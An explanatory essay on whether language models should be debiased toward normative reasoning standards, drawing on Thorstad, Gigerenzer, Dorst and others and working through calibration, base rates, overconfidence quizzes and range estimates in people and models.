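# Should AI systems be trained away from human reasoning patterns labelled as biases?

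## What it means to call a reasoning pattern a bias

In psychology, a cognitive bias is a systematic departure of people's judgments from a chosen standard of good reasoning, usually logic, probability theory or the theory of rational choice. (Writers on AI often also use "bias" to mean prejudice against social groups, which is a separate subject.) The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began the modern study of cognitive biases in the early 1970s. They proposed that people judge uncertain matters by heuristics, mental shortcuts that are quick and usually good enough, and that each shortcut produces characteristic errors from which an experimenter can infer its use. Psychologists later studied the errors for their own sake and identified many more. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) put the number of biases at more than 180.

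Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people wrote and often from people's ratings of their answers, so researchers had reason to try psychologists' bias tests on them. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 such tests and looked for 30 biases in 20 models. A developer who sees such results will probably want to debias the model, which means bringing its judgments closer to the standard the tests use. Whether this improves the model depends on whether that standard is right, and psychologists and philosophers have disagreed for decades about the right standard for human judgment.

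### Three claims in one word

David Thorstad's *Cognitive bias in large language models* describes an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1968. In Thorstad's version, four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and each has another value on its back. People are asked which cards they should turn over to test the rule that every ace has a two on the other side. The correct choice is the ace and the seven, because only an ace paired with something other than a two can break the rule. Far fewer than ten percent of people choose those cards, and people tend to choose the ace and the two instead.

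Anyone who calls this a bias makes three claims: that people tend to turn the ace and the two, that a normative benchmark (the standard, or an answer key derived from it) requires the ace and the seven, and that people who depart from the benchmark are being irrational. An experiment can settle the first claim and a logic textbook the second. "Rational" here means making the best use of one's evidence and resources, which does not guarantee being right, so the third claim needs a further argument that this benchmark suited these people in this situation. Much of the literature skips that argument, though nearly all the disagreement is about it.

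### The usual benchmarks

Most of the benchmarks in this debate come from probability theory, which represents degrees of belief, called credences, as numbers between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow should have a credence of 0.3 that it will not.

Bayes' rule gives the credence a person should have in a hypothesis $H$ after learning some evidence $E$:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

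Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 women have breast cancer, and that a mammogram is positive for 8 of those 10 and for 95 of the 990 women without cancer. Then 103 women test positive and 8 of them have cancer, so a woman who tests positive should be just under 8% confident that she has it. Many people give a number near 80%, which is the share of women with cancer who test positive. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect because the answer doesn't account for how rare the disease is.

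The same women illustrate the martingale property, which requires that the average of a person's possible future credences, weighted by their probability, equal her present credence. Before the test, a woman's credence is 1%. She has a 10.3% chance of a positive result, which would raise her credence to about 7.8%, and an 89.7% chance of a negative result, which would lower it to about 0.2%. The weighted average is 1%, the same as her credence before the test. If she expected the test to raise her credence on average, she should have raised it already.

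Calibration is how closely credences match the frequency of outcomes. A forecaster who announces an 80% chance of rain on each of a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on 80 of them, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if it rains on only 60. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 when it rains and 0.64 when it stays dry, so the calibrated forecaster averages 0.16 over the hundred days. A second forecaster who said 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one would also be perfectly calibrated, but would score 0 because their forecasts distinguish wet days from dry ones.

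These standards can conflict. Bayes' rule and the martingale property concern whether a person's credences are consistent with each other, while calibration and the Brier score concern how well those credences match the world. Thorstad points to work on a trade-off in which gains in accuracy reduce coherence. The more accurate reasoner can therefore score worse on a test that measures only coherence.

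### When a departure may be reasonable

When data are scarce, a crude method with some bias is often more accurate than an unbiased one. Statisticians split a method's expected squared error into the square of its bias (how far off its answers are on average), its variance (how much its answers vary from one sample to the next) and noise that no method can remove. Leaving the noise aside, an unbiased method with a variance of 9 has an error of 9, while a cruder method that is off by 1 on average and has a variance of 4 has an error of 5.

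The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has built a research programme on cases like this. He calls it ecological rationality, the view that people make good use of simple heuristics that fit the structure of their environment. One such heuristic, take-the-best, decides between two options on the first cue that distinguishes them and ignores the rest. *Why we need biased AI* (Fabi and Hagendorff, 2022) cites an example from epidemiology, in which Google Flu Trends, using 45 variables drawn from 50 million search queries, did worse than a rule that relied on the most recent observations.

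Evidence is ambiguous when the rational response to it is unclear, so that even someone who has responded rationally can doubt that they have. This can happen even when a person has plenty of evidence. For example, an employer reading a reference letter that seems slightly cool cannot be sure whether the coolness is a warning or the referee writes that way about everyone. Textbook examples of Bayes' rule leave out this kind of uncertainty, as in the case where a mammogram is clearly positive or negative. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that belief polarization can be reasonable when evidence is ambiguous, and he has also defended some apparent overconfidence.

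Then there are the limits of memory and computation. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose judging a method of reasoning by its results net of the time, memory and computation it uses, an approach they call resource rationality. In simplified form, the best heuristic $h^{*}$ among the set $H_B$ that a given brain $B$ can run is

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in H_B}\; \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]$$

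where $u$ is the value of the resulting judgment or decision and the cost covers whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. People do not have to solve this equation in their heads. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood and practice have mostly solved it for them.

The equation can help explain anchoring, the tendency of people's numerical estimates to drift toward whatever number they had in mind beforehand. *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* (Lieder, 2020) describes a model in which a person starts at the anchor and adjusts step by step. The anchor has no influence left after 250 adjustments, but each one takes time, and the best stopping point comes so early that the estimate is still skewed toward the anchor. The model predicts more anchoring when time is penalized more heavily and less when errors are, and two experiments found this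 pattern.

Lieder treats availability bias, the tendency to overrate events that come easily to mind, in a similar way. Someone who can imagine only a few outcomes before choosing does best to imagine each one in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its value lies from the average. If a disaster has a probability of 0.01 and lies 99 units from the average, and an ordinary outcome has a probability of 0.99 and lies 1 unit from it, the two products are equal, so the person should picture the disaster half the time. The person can afterwards correct for having pictured the disaster more often than it would happen, but with only a few imagined cases some overestimation remains.

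Studies have found people falling short of resource rationality, even though a theorist whose model doesn't fit the data could always excuse the misfit by assuming some further mental effort. Lieder reports that people were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been in a set of risky-choice problems, and Lieder and Griffiths cite evidence that people making quick perceptual judgments gather too much information before deciding. It is still not quite settled whether resource rationality is a standard for judging reasoning or a tool for modelling it. Lieder's summary of his dissertation presents it as a "normative standard of human rationality", while the article with Griffiths offers it as a modelling tool and denies that its purpose is to be "a new standard of normativity".

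Finally, people may be pursuing a goal other than the experimenter's. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that people facing Wason's cards want to find out whether aces and twos tend to go together, as they would with a rule of thumb in daily life. If both are rare, turning the two is informative, because an ace on its back would be a surprising coincidence unless the rule held. Turning the seven reveals little, because its other side probably isn't an ace whether or not the rule holds. On that reading, the popular choice is right. The ultimatum game is a plainer case. One player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Refusing a stingy offer is a mistake if the responder wants only the money, but it is sensible if they want to discourage such offers.

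Kahneman and Tversky thought that arguments of this type excused people's errors too easily. Gigerenzer had written that "biases are not biases", and much of his case concerned how people handle frequencies ("how many women out of 100?") as opposed to the probability of a single event. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, answered that he had misrepresented their position and ignored critical evidence, and that judgments of frequency also show large and systematic biases. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, replied that they had misdescribed him in turn, and that he objected to unnecessarily narrow norms of sound reasoning and to heuristics so vague that they "explain everything and nothing".

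Those on Kahneman and Tversky's side of this dispute hold that judgments should meet the benchmark even when the shortcut behind them is understandable. This view is partly right, and none of the four reasons changes that. A patient who gives herself a 40% chance of dying this week and a 30% chance of dying this year has made a mistake, even if she was tired and her method was the best available to her. A doctor with more time should not adopt her answer.

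Heuristics can be defended because they save effort or because they improve accuracy when data is scarce, and these defences apply differently to machines. A language model has a finite amount of computation for each answer, but its limits and trade-offs are very different from a person's, so a defence based on resource rationality has to be worked out separately for the model. The argument from scarce data applies to machines more easily. Fabi and Hagendorff report that Gigerenzer's group regards better accuracy as the main benefit of heuristics and saved effort as a by-product, and a machine would be able to benefit from better accuracy however much computing power it had.

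### Thorstad's two-sided position

Thorstad has extended the debate about human biases to language models most fully. Because many philosophers doubt that norms of reasoning apply to software at all, he uses a surrogate definition, on which a pattern in a model's output counts as a cognitive bias if it would be one in a human doing the same task. He then examines three published allegations of bias and finds each weaker than it looks.

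Thorstad's first case also uses the card task. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave versions of it to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, which made the logically correct choice at most about half the time, and in many conditions no more than a fifth of the time. Like people, it often turned the card that Oaksford and Chater recommend. Five rounds of practice moved its answers substantially closer to the logical ones. Thorstad concludes that anyone who accepts the probabilistic defence of human choosers should accept it for Chinchilla, which also showed it could learn the logical reading. This conditional claim is fair, but it leaves open whether the model was pursuing anything like uncertainty reduction or had picked up the human pattern from human text.

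His second case is stronger, because the benchmark itself is wrong. Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 on descriptions of how pairs of drugs interact, sorted under five labels, one of which ("negative") means no interaction and covers 85.2% of the data. They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and asked the model to classify the result. They held that an unbiased model would give each label a probability of 20%, and they counted any distance from 20% as availability bias. But a model that has learned that most pairs do not interact should guess "negative" when it has nothing else to go on, because under Bayes' rule the prior stays the same without new evidence. The 20% also depends on how many labels someone chose. If the four kinds of interaction were merged into one label, the supposedly unbiased probability of "negative" would rise to 50%.

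Thorstad adds that the model, if anything, relied too little on what it had learned. That is true at the end of training, when the reported score of 52.0 means that it chose "negative" 72% of the time. But after only 100 training examples the score was 77.7, which means that it chose "negative" nearly 98% of the time. That looks like over-reliance, unless those 100 examples were unusually lopsided. So the answer key was wrong, but the model may also have made real errors that could have been identified with a better key.

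In the remaining case, which concerns anchoring in computer code, Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt placed a tempting but incorrect partial solution before each of a set of programming problems. Two code-writing models, Codex and CodeGen, became less accurate and often copied the incorrect lines. Thorstad objects that the planted code was relevant to the problem and that the models had learned from prompts written by people who were mostly trying to help. He adds that relying on relevant information is a bias only if one relies on it too much, and that Jones and Steinhardt did not try to show that the models did. This defence seems the weakest of the three. The prompts also contained a description of the task and examples of correct output, which were evidence against the planted lines. And a programmer whose project is full of old, broken code needs a tool that can ignore it.

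Thorstad also accepts that some biases are real. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Thorstad, 2024), a short summary of an earlier version of the paper, accepts Talboy and Fuller's finding on framing. They used Tversky and Kahneman's story of a disease expected to kill 600 people and two programmes for fighting it, described once by how many people each would save and once by how many would die. ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard each preferred one programme under the first wording and the other under the second, although Bard was consistent when the researchers tested it again six months later. Thorstad judges this effect well evidenced and undesirable. None of the four reasons does much to justify it, since the facts are the same under both wordings and comparing them takes almost no computation. The revised paper is more reserved and lists framing among the allegations that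 still need assessing. Thorstad still insists there that defenders of human reasoning are not Panglossians, people who think that every bias is merely apparent, and that future work should find out which biases models have and how to reduce them.

Talboy and Fuller's study also contains both good and bad benchmarks. One item describes Steve, a shy and helpful man, and asks how likely he is to hold each of five jobs. They count it as correct to call all five equally likely, because the prompt gives no base rates. That repeats Lin and Ng's mistake. A description can be evidence, people know roughly how common various jobs are, and the two are very unlikely to balance out exactly for all five. In another item, they removed the numbers from the mammogram problem but still scored the answers against 7.7%, which nobody could work out without those numbers. These problems don't affect the framing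 result, because it comes from comparing answers to the same question asked in two ways and doesn't require a correct answer to score against.

### A proposal to build biases in

Fabi and Hagendorff want engineers to build some biases into models, which goes further than defending the biases models already have. Every learning algorithm needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some generalisations over others, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of data. They suggest modelling some of these preferences on human cognitive biases. This should help when data are scarce, noise is high and the future may not resemble the past. They exempt stable, well-defined problems such as chess and Go, where complex methods work better because data and computing power are ample.

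Their direct evidence is thin, as they acknowledge. The clearest example is a spam filter that Taniguchi, Sato and Shirakawa designed with two human tendencies: inferring "if b, then a" from "if a, then b", and assuming that a thing with one name cannot have another. It outperformed existing methods on small, skewed sets of messages. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) cites the same filter to support a similar proposal. Most of the other evidence consists of forecasting contests in which simple methods beat complex ones, but a method can be simple without reproducing a human bias. The winner of one such contest combined a simple smoothing rule with a neural network, which is better evidence for mixing the two approaches than for using heuristics alone.

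The argument also shifts between two meanings of "bias". A statistical bias that lowers total error doesn't violate any standard that anyone should care about, so its usefulness doesn't justify neglecting base rates. Talboy and Fuller reject the proposal for this reason, giving the example of a diagnosis that ignores how rare a disease is and leads to harmful, unnecessary treatment. Fabi and Hagendorff's own example of an image classifier supports the same objection. The network learned to read X-rays partly from a metal token that one hospital left on its scans, and it failed on images from elsewhere. They call such shortcuts ecologically rational within the original setting, which is true in their sense, but a hospital buying the software would want to know whether that setting includes its own scans.

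### Where developers meet the question

Developers face this question in training objectives, in evaluations and in what their models learn from human judgment. A training objective is the quantity a model is trained to improve. If the developer chooses the Brier score, the model will tend to lose any habit that makes it less accurate on the training questions, even if the habit was reasonable in a person. That is easy to defend for forecasts, which can be checked against the actual weather or election result. It is harder to defend training a model to agree with an answer key like Lin and Ng's, because that would teach the model to discard something true it had learned.

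A developer evaluating a model has to decide what a departure from the answer key means. *OptimismBench* (2026) includes a control that helps with this. When a scenario stated the base rate, all 16 models reported it faithfully. When they had to infer a probability, 14 leaned toward optimism and two, both from Anthropic, leaned toward pessimism. The control rules out the explanation that the models cannot repeat a number. It does not show which of the four reasons, if any, might excuse the lean, and the case for training it away depends on none of them doing so.

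Learning from people is the most awkward of the three, because the same data contain both the benchmark and the bias. Gulati and colleagues point out that systems trained on past decisions in courts, college admissions or hiring learn from data that reflect the gambler's fallacy, the habit of letting earlier outcomes sway predictions about independent later ones. A developer would want to remove that fallacy. But if a player in the ultimatum game turns down two dollars out of ten, the data look the same whether the player misunderstood the rules or objected to the split. In the first case, the model should learn what the player would have chosen had they understood the rules, but in the second, correcting the choice discards the preference the developer was trying to learn.

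## Overconfidence in people: a quiz about city populations

Daniel Kahneman once said that if he had a magic wand, he would use it to eliminate overconfidence. Much of the evidence that people are overconfident comes from quizzes. Researchers ask questions with two possible answers, such as whether San Jose or Seattle has the larger population, and have people rate their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. They then group the answers by confidence and calculate what percentage of each group is right. On many quizzes, people are right less often than their confidence implies.

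Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, accepts this finding but disputes what researchers usually conclude from it. He calls people over-calibrated when their confidence exceeds the share of their answers that are correct, and overconfident when it exceeds what their evidence warrants. Anyone with an answer key can check for over-calibration, but overconfidence is harder to establish because the key doesn't show how much confidence the evidence warranted.

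Dorst separates three quantities for the answers in which a quiz-taker, Calvin, is 80% confident. Calvin's average confidence, $C$, is 0.8. $T$ is the share of these answers that are true, and $\bar{R}$ is the average confidence that would be rational given his evidence. Calvin is over-calibrated if $T < C$ and overconfident if $\bar{R} < C$. Researchers measure $C$ and $T$ and use $T$ in place of $\bar{R}$. Dorst calls this step the right-and-rational inference, and he knows of no study that states the assumptions it requires.

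A rational person does expect to be calibrated, which makes the step look safe. If Calvin is 80% confident in each of 50 unrelated answers, then by the laws of probability he should expect about 40 to be right. But that is what he should expect before he sees the answers. A researcher who has marked the quiz knows things Calvin didn't, and no theorem guarantees that she should expect a rational Calvin to be calibrated.

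### Rational people who are badly calibrated

Dorst's clearest example is an urn that holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. Before the draw, a person should be 60% confident that each toss will land heads. But all ten tosses will land the same way, so either 100% or 0% of the claims she holds with 60% confidence will be true. She knows in advance that she will be miscalibrated, yet 60% is still the best estimate she can give.

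If she repeated the exercise with many fresh draws, about 60% of her claims would come true and she would look well calibrated. A single round can be misleading because all ten tosses use the same coin, so they amount to one test of her judgment rather than ten.

People can also be rational and wrong because of bad evidence or bad luck. Dorst imagines a student, Georgie, whose geography teacher gave her an outdated textbook, and a coin with a 60% bias toward heads that lands heads on only 30 of 100 tosses. Selecting which answers to count can also make a person over-calibrated, however well she reasoned. If a researcher picks out only the answers a person got wrong, 0% of them are correct, even though the person was at least 50% confident in each.

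### When a bad score does count against someone

Dorst still sees some value in the quizzes, which he illustrates with a story about Bianca, who says she can read the markings on some ancient magic coins and tell how strongly each coin is biased. The coins are gone, but stone tablets survive with a coin's markings on one side and the result of a toss on the other. Nobody else can read the markings, but anyone can test Bianca by showing her the markings on many tablets, writing down her predictions and her confidence in each, and then checking the results. If 79% of the predictions she makes with 80% confidence are right, that is good evidence that she can read the coins, while a figure of only 60% would be evidence that she can't.

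The test works because two conditions hold, and Dorst carries both over to Calvin. Let $g_1, \dots, g_n$ be the claims that Calvin's 80% answers are right, and let $P$ be the researcher's credences before she sees any results. Deference requires that if she somehow learned that the average rational confidence in those answers was $x$, she would have a credence of $x$ in each of them:

$$P(g_i \mid \bar{R} = x) = x$$

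Independence requires that, once she knows the average rational confidence, learning that some of the answers are right and others wrong would not change her credence in the rest:

$$P(g_i \mid \bar{R} = x,\; g_j, \dots, \neg g_k, \dots) = P(g_i \mid \bar{R} = x)$$

Deference is reasonable when Calvin has all of the researcher's information and more, just as it is reasonable to defer to a weather forecaster. When both conditions hold, the researcher should be confident that $T$ will be close to $\bar{R}$, so over-calibration is evidence of overconfidence. Suppose Calvin is 80% confident in each of 50 answers, and the researcher initially thinks $\bar{R}$ is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60% to 99%. Her credence that $\bar{R}$ is below 75%, which Dorst counts as substantial overconfidence on Calvin's part, is then 37.5%. If 70% of the answers prove correct, her credence should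 rise to 78% by Bayes' rule.

Deference fails in the case of Georgie's textbook because the researcher knows the book is out of date and Georgie doesn't. Independence fails in the urn case because one toss that lands heads settles how all the others will land.

Philosophers have reasons to doubt Deference even in simple cases. If the same evidence permits more than one reasonable credence, the researcher's standards might be more cautious than Calvin's. If a rational person can be unsure what the rational response is, as with ambiguous evidence, Deference must sometimes fail. Dorst leaves open whether the right-and-rational inference still holds on these views. But a critic who rejects Deference for these reasons also undermines the usual reading of the quizzes, which depends on it.

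### What the overall score does to the inference

When researchers look at Calvin's 80% answers, they already know his hit rate, the share of all his answers that were right. Dorst argues that they can learn little from the hit rate alone about whether Calvin is overconfident, because it depends on which of the two cities he picks, not on how sure he is of his choice. Even a badly overconfident person will usually pick the city that the evidence favours, and so will score about as well as if he were rational.

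But a surprisingly low hit rate does change what the researcher should expect from a rational Calvin. In the extreme case where every answer is wrong, none of his 80% answers are right, whatever his evidence warranted. Milder cases work the same way:

$$P(g_i \mid \bar{R} = 0.8,\ \text{low hit rate}) < 0.8$$

Suppose learning the hit rate lowers her expectations by ten points at every confidence level. Then a rational Calvin should be right about 70% of the time when he is 80% confident. If she finds exactly that, her credence that he is substantially overconfident should fall from 37.5% to 22%. Without the hit rate, the same finding would have raised it to 78%.

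The claim that hit rates are not evidence of overconfidence seems too strong. If Calvin had been 80% confident in every answer on the quiz, his hit rate would be the share of his 80% answers that were right, and Dorst agrees that this share can be evidence. The hit rate is uninformative only if we ignore how confident Calvin was overall. Still, even a perfect reasoner will be miscalibrated on quizzes with unusual scores, and Dorst ran a simulation to measure how much.

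In the simulation, each quiz gives Bianca a set of coins whose biases range evenly from 50% to 100%. She reads each bias perfectly and announces it as her confidence, so she is perfectly calibrated across all the quizzes. Dorst then grouped the quizzes by hit rate. Her average confidence was 75% on quizzes where 75% of her guesses were right, 77% where 90% were right, and 72.7% where only 60% were right. So a reasoner who judges every coin correctly looks over-calibrated by nearly 13 points on hard quizzes and under-calibrated by 13 points on easy ones.

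This happens because a quiz can go badly in two ways. It may contain more weakly biased coins than usual, which Bianca notices, or more coins than usual may land against their bias, which she can't foresee. Luck matters far more than the mix of coins. Among coins with evenly spread biases, those that land as she guesses have an average bias of 7/9, or about 78%, and those that don't average 2/3, or about 67%. If she gets 60% of a quiz right, her average confidence should therefore be 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 67%, or about 73%. It would stay between 67% and 78% whatever her score.

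Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have repeatedly found it in people and, more recently, in language models. People are over-calibrated on hard tests, which Dorst defines as those with a hit rate below 75%, and under-calibrated on easy ones. The common explanation is that people don't adjust enough for difficulty. Bianca shows that some version of the effect would appear even if they adjusted as well as anyone could.

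Dorst grants that calibration scores are a great guide to how wrong past judgments were and how to do better. But anyone who trains a forecaster, whether a person or a model, has to choose the questions carefully. If a coach collected the quizzes on which Bianca scored 60% and taught her to lower her confidence to match, she would be underconfident on the next ordinary quiz.

### What 200 people did

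Dorst then ran his own quiz with 200 US residents recruited online. He formed all 190 possible pairs from the 20 most populous American cities and gave each person 20 of them at random, plus one question to check that they were paying attention. He excluded the one person who failed the check. For each pair, people picked the city they thought was larger and gave their confidence from 50% to 100%. Afterwards he called a question easy if more than 75% of the answers to it were right and hard if fewer were.

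| Questions | Average confidence | Correct | Confidence of an ideal reasoner with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 75.1% | 45.2% | 72% |
| Easy | 84.7% | 92.1% | 77% |
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% | 74% |

The last column repeats the calculation for Bianca with each of the scores in the study.

On the hard questions, people were 75% confident but did worse than chance. An ideal reasoner with the same score would have been almost as confident. Dorst sorted the questions by their results, and when people do worse than chance, their evidence must be misleading. Many of them presumably picked Seattle over San Jose because they had heard more about Seattle.

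The participants compare worse with an ideal reasoner on the easy questions, even though they look better calibrated there than she would. They look better only because they were nearly eight points more confident than she would have been. Both comparisons assume that rational confidence ranged evenly from 50% to 100%. If many pairs were obvious, as any pair with New York in it should be, the ideal figures would be somewhat higher.

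Dorst himself compared whole calibration curves, which plot the share of correct answers at each level of confidence. The perfect reasoner's curves deviated a lot from the diagonal line that represents perfect calibration, but they were steeper than the participants' curves, so participants' accuracy rose less with confidence than it should have. If this model suits the test, people departed substantially from perfect rationality, though by less than a comparison with the diagonal would suggest.

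Dorst then added random errors to the simulated reasoner's judgments, so that her stated confidence could be above or below the rational figure. This version came close to the participants' curves, but only when the errors were very large, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points on a scale only 50 points wide. That was the largest value he had allowed for in his plan. Someone who errs by that much is rational on average only in a rather weak sense, because she will often be nearly certain of things she ought to doubt.

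Simulated quizzes also hardly ever went as badly as the real hard questions. Of 8 million trials, only 183 had a hit rate of 51.5% or lower, while the real rate was 45.2%. Dorst attributes this to the Independence assumption. All the questions were about the same subject, so a person with misleading evidence about one pair of cities probably has misleading evidence about others. He therefore tried a model in which the evidence on each whole quiz is too strong or too weak by a random amount. Very low scores became much more likely, the curves fitted well, and the best-fitting errors halved to 15 points. He had built this model before the study but thought of applying it only after seeing the results, and he warns readers to treat the comparison with considerable caution.

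If evidence is as likely to be too weak as too strong, rational people should be over-calibrated on some subjects and under-calibrated on others, with no gap on average. The participants were over-calibrated by almost 12 points on the test as a whole, which Dorst hadn't expected. It would take quizzes on many subjects, chosen without regard to difficulty, to tell whether he happened to pick a misleading subject or people are generally too sure of themselves. Dorst offers the study only as a proof of concept. It gives good reason to think the diagonal is the wrong line to compare people with, but much less reason to think people are rational.

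In the Dunning–Kruger effect, people who do badly on a test overrate their performance by more than people who do well. Those at the 20th percentile might place themselves at the 50th, for example, while those at the 50th place themselves at the 60th. Dorst suggests that some of this gap, too, is to be expected from rational people on a hard test. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) modelled a person who starts with a belief about their own ability and updates it by Bayes' rule according to how each answer seemed to go. The model produced a version of the effect without assuming any special defect in poor performers.

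They then ran two studies on grammar and logical reasoning, with about 4,000 participants in each. The results favoured a version of the model in which low scorers are worse at telling which of their answers are right. So rational updating can produce this kind of pattern, but low scorers also seem to miss evidence of their own mistakes.

### Why people give ranges that are too narrow

Some researchers think ranges provide better evidence of overconfidence than two-choice quizzes. When people are asked for a range they are 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the population of the United Kingdom, their range typically contains the true value only 40% to 60% of the time. People almost never give ranges that are too wide. In a blog post, Dorst and the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern argue that people who answer such questions are mostly offering a good guess rather than a 90% range.

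People give ranges of about the same width whatever confidence level the researcher requests. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, Teigen and Jørgensen found that software developers estimating how long tasks would take gave equally wide ranges for 90%, 75% and 50% confidence. People also doubt their own ranges. In one study, participants gave ten ranges that were each supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the right answer, then guessed on average that six of them did.

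Finally, how overconfident people appear depends on how they are asked. In one study, people gave ranges that they were supposed to be 80% sure contained the true value. Ranges they gave directly contained it 39% of the time, compared with 57% when they gave the lower and upper limits in answer to separate questions. If people were simply too sure of what they knew, both ways of asking should have given similar results.

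Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, had already worked out a theory of guessing that could explain the difference. Suppose a student named Latif is choosing among four law schools, and past figures give him a 38% chance of picking Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. "Yale" is a sensible guess about where he will go, even though it is probably wrong. "Yale or Harvard" is sensible too. "One of those four" is certain to be right but tells the listener nothing. A guesser therefore has to trade accuracy against informativeness, which Dorst and Mandelkern measure by the share of possible answers that a guess rules out. The expected value of a guess $p$ in answer to a question $Q$ is

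$$P(p) \times J^{\,Q_p}$$

where $Q_p$ is the share of answers ruled out and $J$, which is at least 1, is how much the guesser values being informative. When $J$ is 1, only the chance of being right counts, and the best guess is to name all four schools. "Yale or Harvard" is best when $J$ lies between 2.8 and 10.25, and "Yale" is best when it is higher.

The same formula applies to ranges. If we divide the possible populations of the United Kingdom into ten bands of 10 million each, "60 to 80 million" rules out eight bands and "50 to 100 million" rules out five. Someone who thinks the narrow range has a 60% chance of being right and the wide one a 90% chance will still prefer the narrow one if $J$ is above about 3.9, well below the value needed to guess "Yale". Dorst and Mandelkern simulated people with perfectly calibrated credences, who began to give ranges that were too narrow at a $J$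 of 3 or 4. The temptation to give a narrow range disappears when people name the two limits separately, because a lower limit of 60 million rules out as many rival answers as a lower limit of 50 million.

At best, this explains 18 of the 41 points between 39% and the 80% that researchers asked for. The other 23 points remain when people name the limits separately. Dorst's paper suggests that the difficulty of the test could explain such a shortfall. Suppose a test is so hard that only 75% of the claims people hold with 95% confidence are true. Then the true value falls below their lower limit 25% of the time and above their upper limit another 25%, so their 90% ranges miss half the time. But this explanation works only for hard tests, because on easy ones people's ranges should be wide enough or too wide, and researchers hardly ever find that.

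There is better evidence that people like narrow ranges. Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated an experiment by Yaniv and Foster. They gave 98 people pairs of estimates along with the correct answer and asked which estimate was better. The United Nations has 193 members, but 76% of people preferred "165 to 185" to "40 to 300", even though only the wider range contains the answer. A formula that weighs closeness to the truth against width predicted people's choices best. Quillien and colleagues favour a different account, which predicted the choices nearly as well. It treats a range as a compressed summary of everything the speaker considers possible.

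On their account, listeners take a range to extend about 0.67 standard deviations to either side of the speaker's best estimate, which covers 50% of the possibilities on a bell curve. If speakers choose their ranges the same way, the ranges will contain the truth about half the time even when the speakers aren't overconfident. These preferences could also cause trouble for a chatbot that learns from people's ratings, because raters might reward it for a narrow range that misses the truth.

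But the researchers asked for a range with an 80% or 90% chance of being right, and a commenter on the blog post pointed out that this is a request for a wider range than usual. Giving the usual range is then a mistake, however useful it is in conversation. Dorst and Mandelkern concede that people misunderstand the question, but they think the habit behind the mistake is a good one. To be right 90% of the time, people would have to make their ranges 5 to 17 times wider, which would make them less useful, just as it doesn't help a cook to hear that a dinner guest will arrive "between 5 and 8". Dorst compares the mistake to errors in the Stroop task, in which people have to name the colour a word is printed in and sometimes say the word itself. Those errors come from a habit of reading quickly that serves people well.

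Another commenter said he would call people irrational if they understood the request, had a financial incentive to be well calibrated and still got it wrong. Dorst agreed that this would be evidence of irrationality, but replied that most studies don't offer suitable incentives and that it is hard to see how they could. Paying people whenever their range contains the truth encourages them to give enormous ranges. If they are paid for getting exactly nine ranges out of ten right, they have an incentive to give nine that run from zero to infinity and one that is obviously wrong.

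However, one suitable rule for an 80% range is to charge people one cent for each unit of width and ten cents for each unit by which the truth falls outside the range. Raising the upper limit by one unit costs one cent and saves, on average, ten cents times the chance that the truth is above the new limit, so it is worth raising the limit until that chance falls to 10%. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so the best range leaves a 10% chance that the truth is above it and a 10% chance that it is below.

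*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* gives a rival explanation for narrow ranges, that people imagine a few possible values and base the range on those. Suppose a person imagines $n$ values, with the right probabilities, and gives the range from the lowest to the highest. The probability that this range contains the truth is $(n-1)/(n+1)$, which is only 67% for five values. On this account, people should do much better when they judge a range that someone else has chosen, and the paper cites earlier studies in which their judgements of such ranges were well calibrated.

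Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) found in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* that some overconfidence remains even when researchers choose the ranges and ask people for probabilities, such as the chance that a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia commutes for 20 to 30 minutes. People can't narrow the range to make their answer more informative, so Dorst and Mandelkern's explanation doesn't apply.

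In three experiments on everyday matters such as commutes, house prices and temperatures, people spread their probabilities about as widely as the real values varied. The spread should have been wider, because people didn't know exactly where the real values were centred. If commutes vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and a person's estimate of the average commute is uncertain by another 10 minutes, her probabilities should have a standard deviation of about 14 minutes. The participants knew their knowledge was limited but didn't know how to allow for that in their answers.

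## Overconfidence in language models: measuring calibration and training for it

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the kind of quiz that Dorst gave people. They used six sets of questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. (If every question counts equally, the paper's figures for the separate sets average about 81% and 72%, which is still a nine-point gap.) The researchers call this gap overconfidence. In Dorst's terms it is over-calibration, because it doesn't yet show how much confidence the models' evidence warranted.

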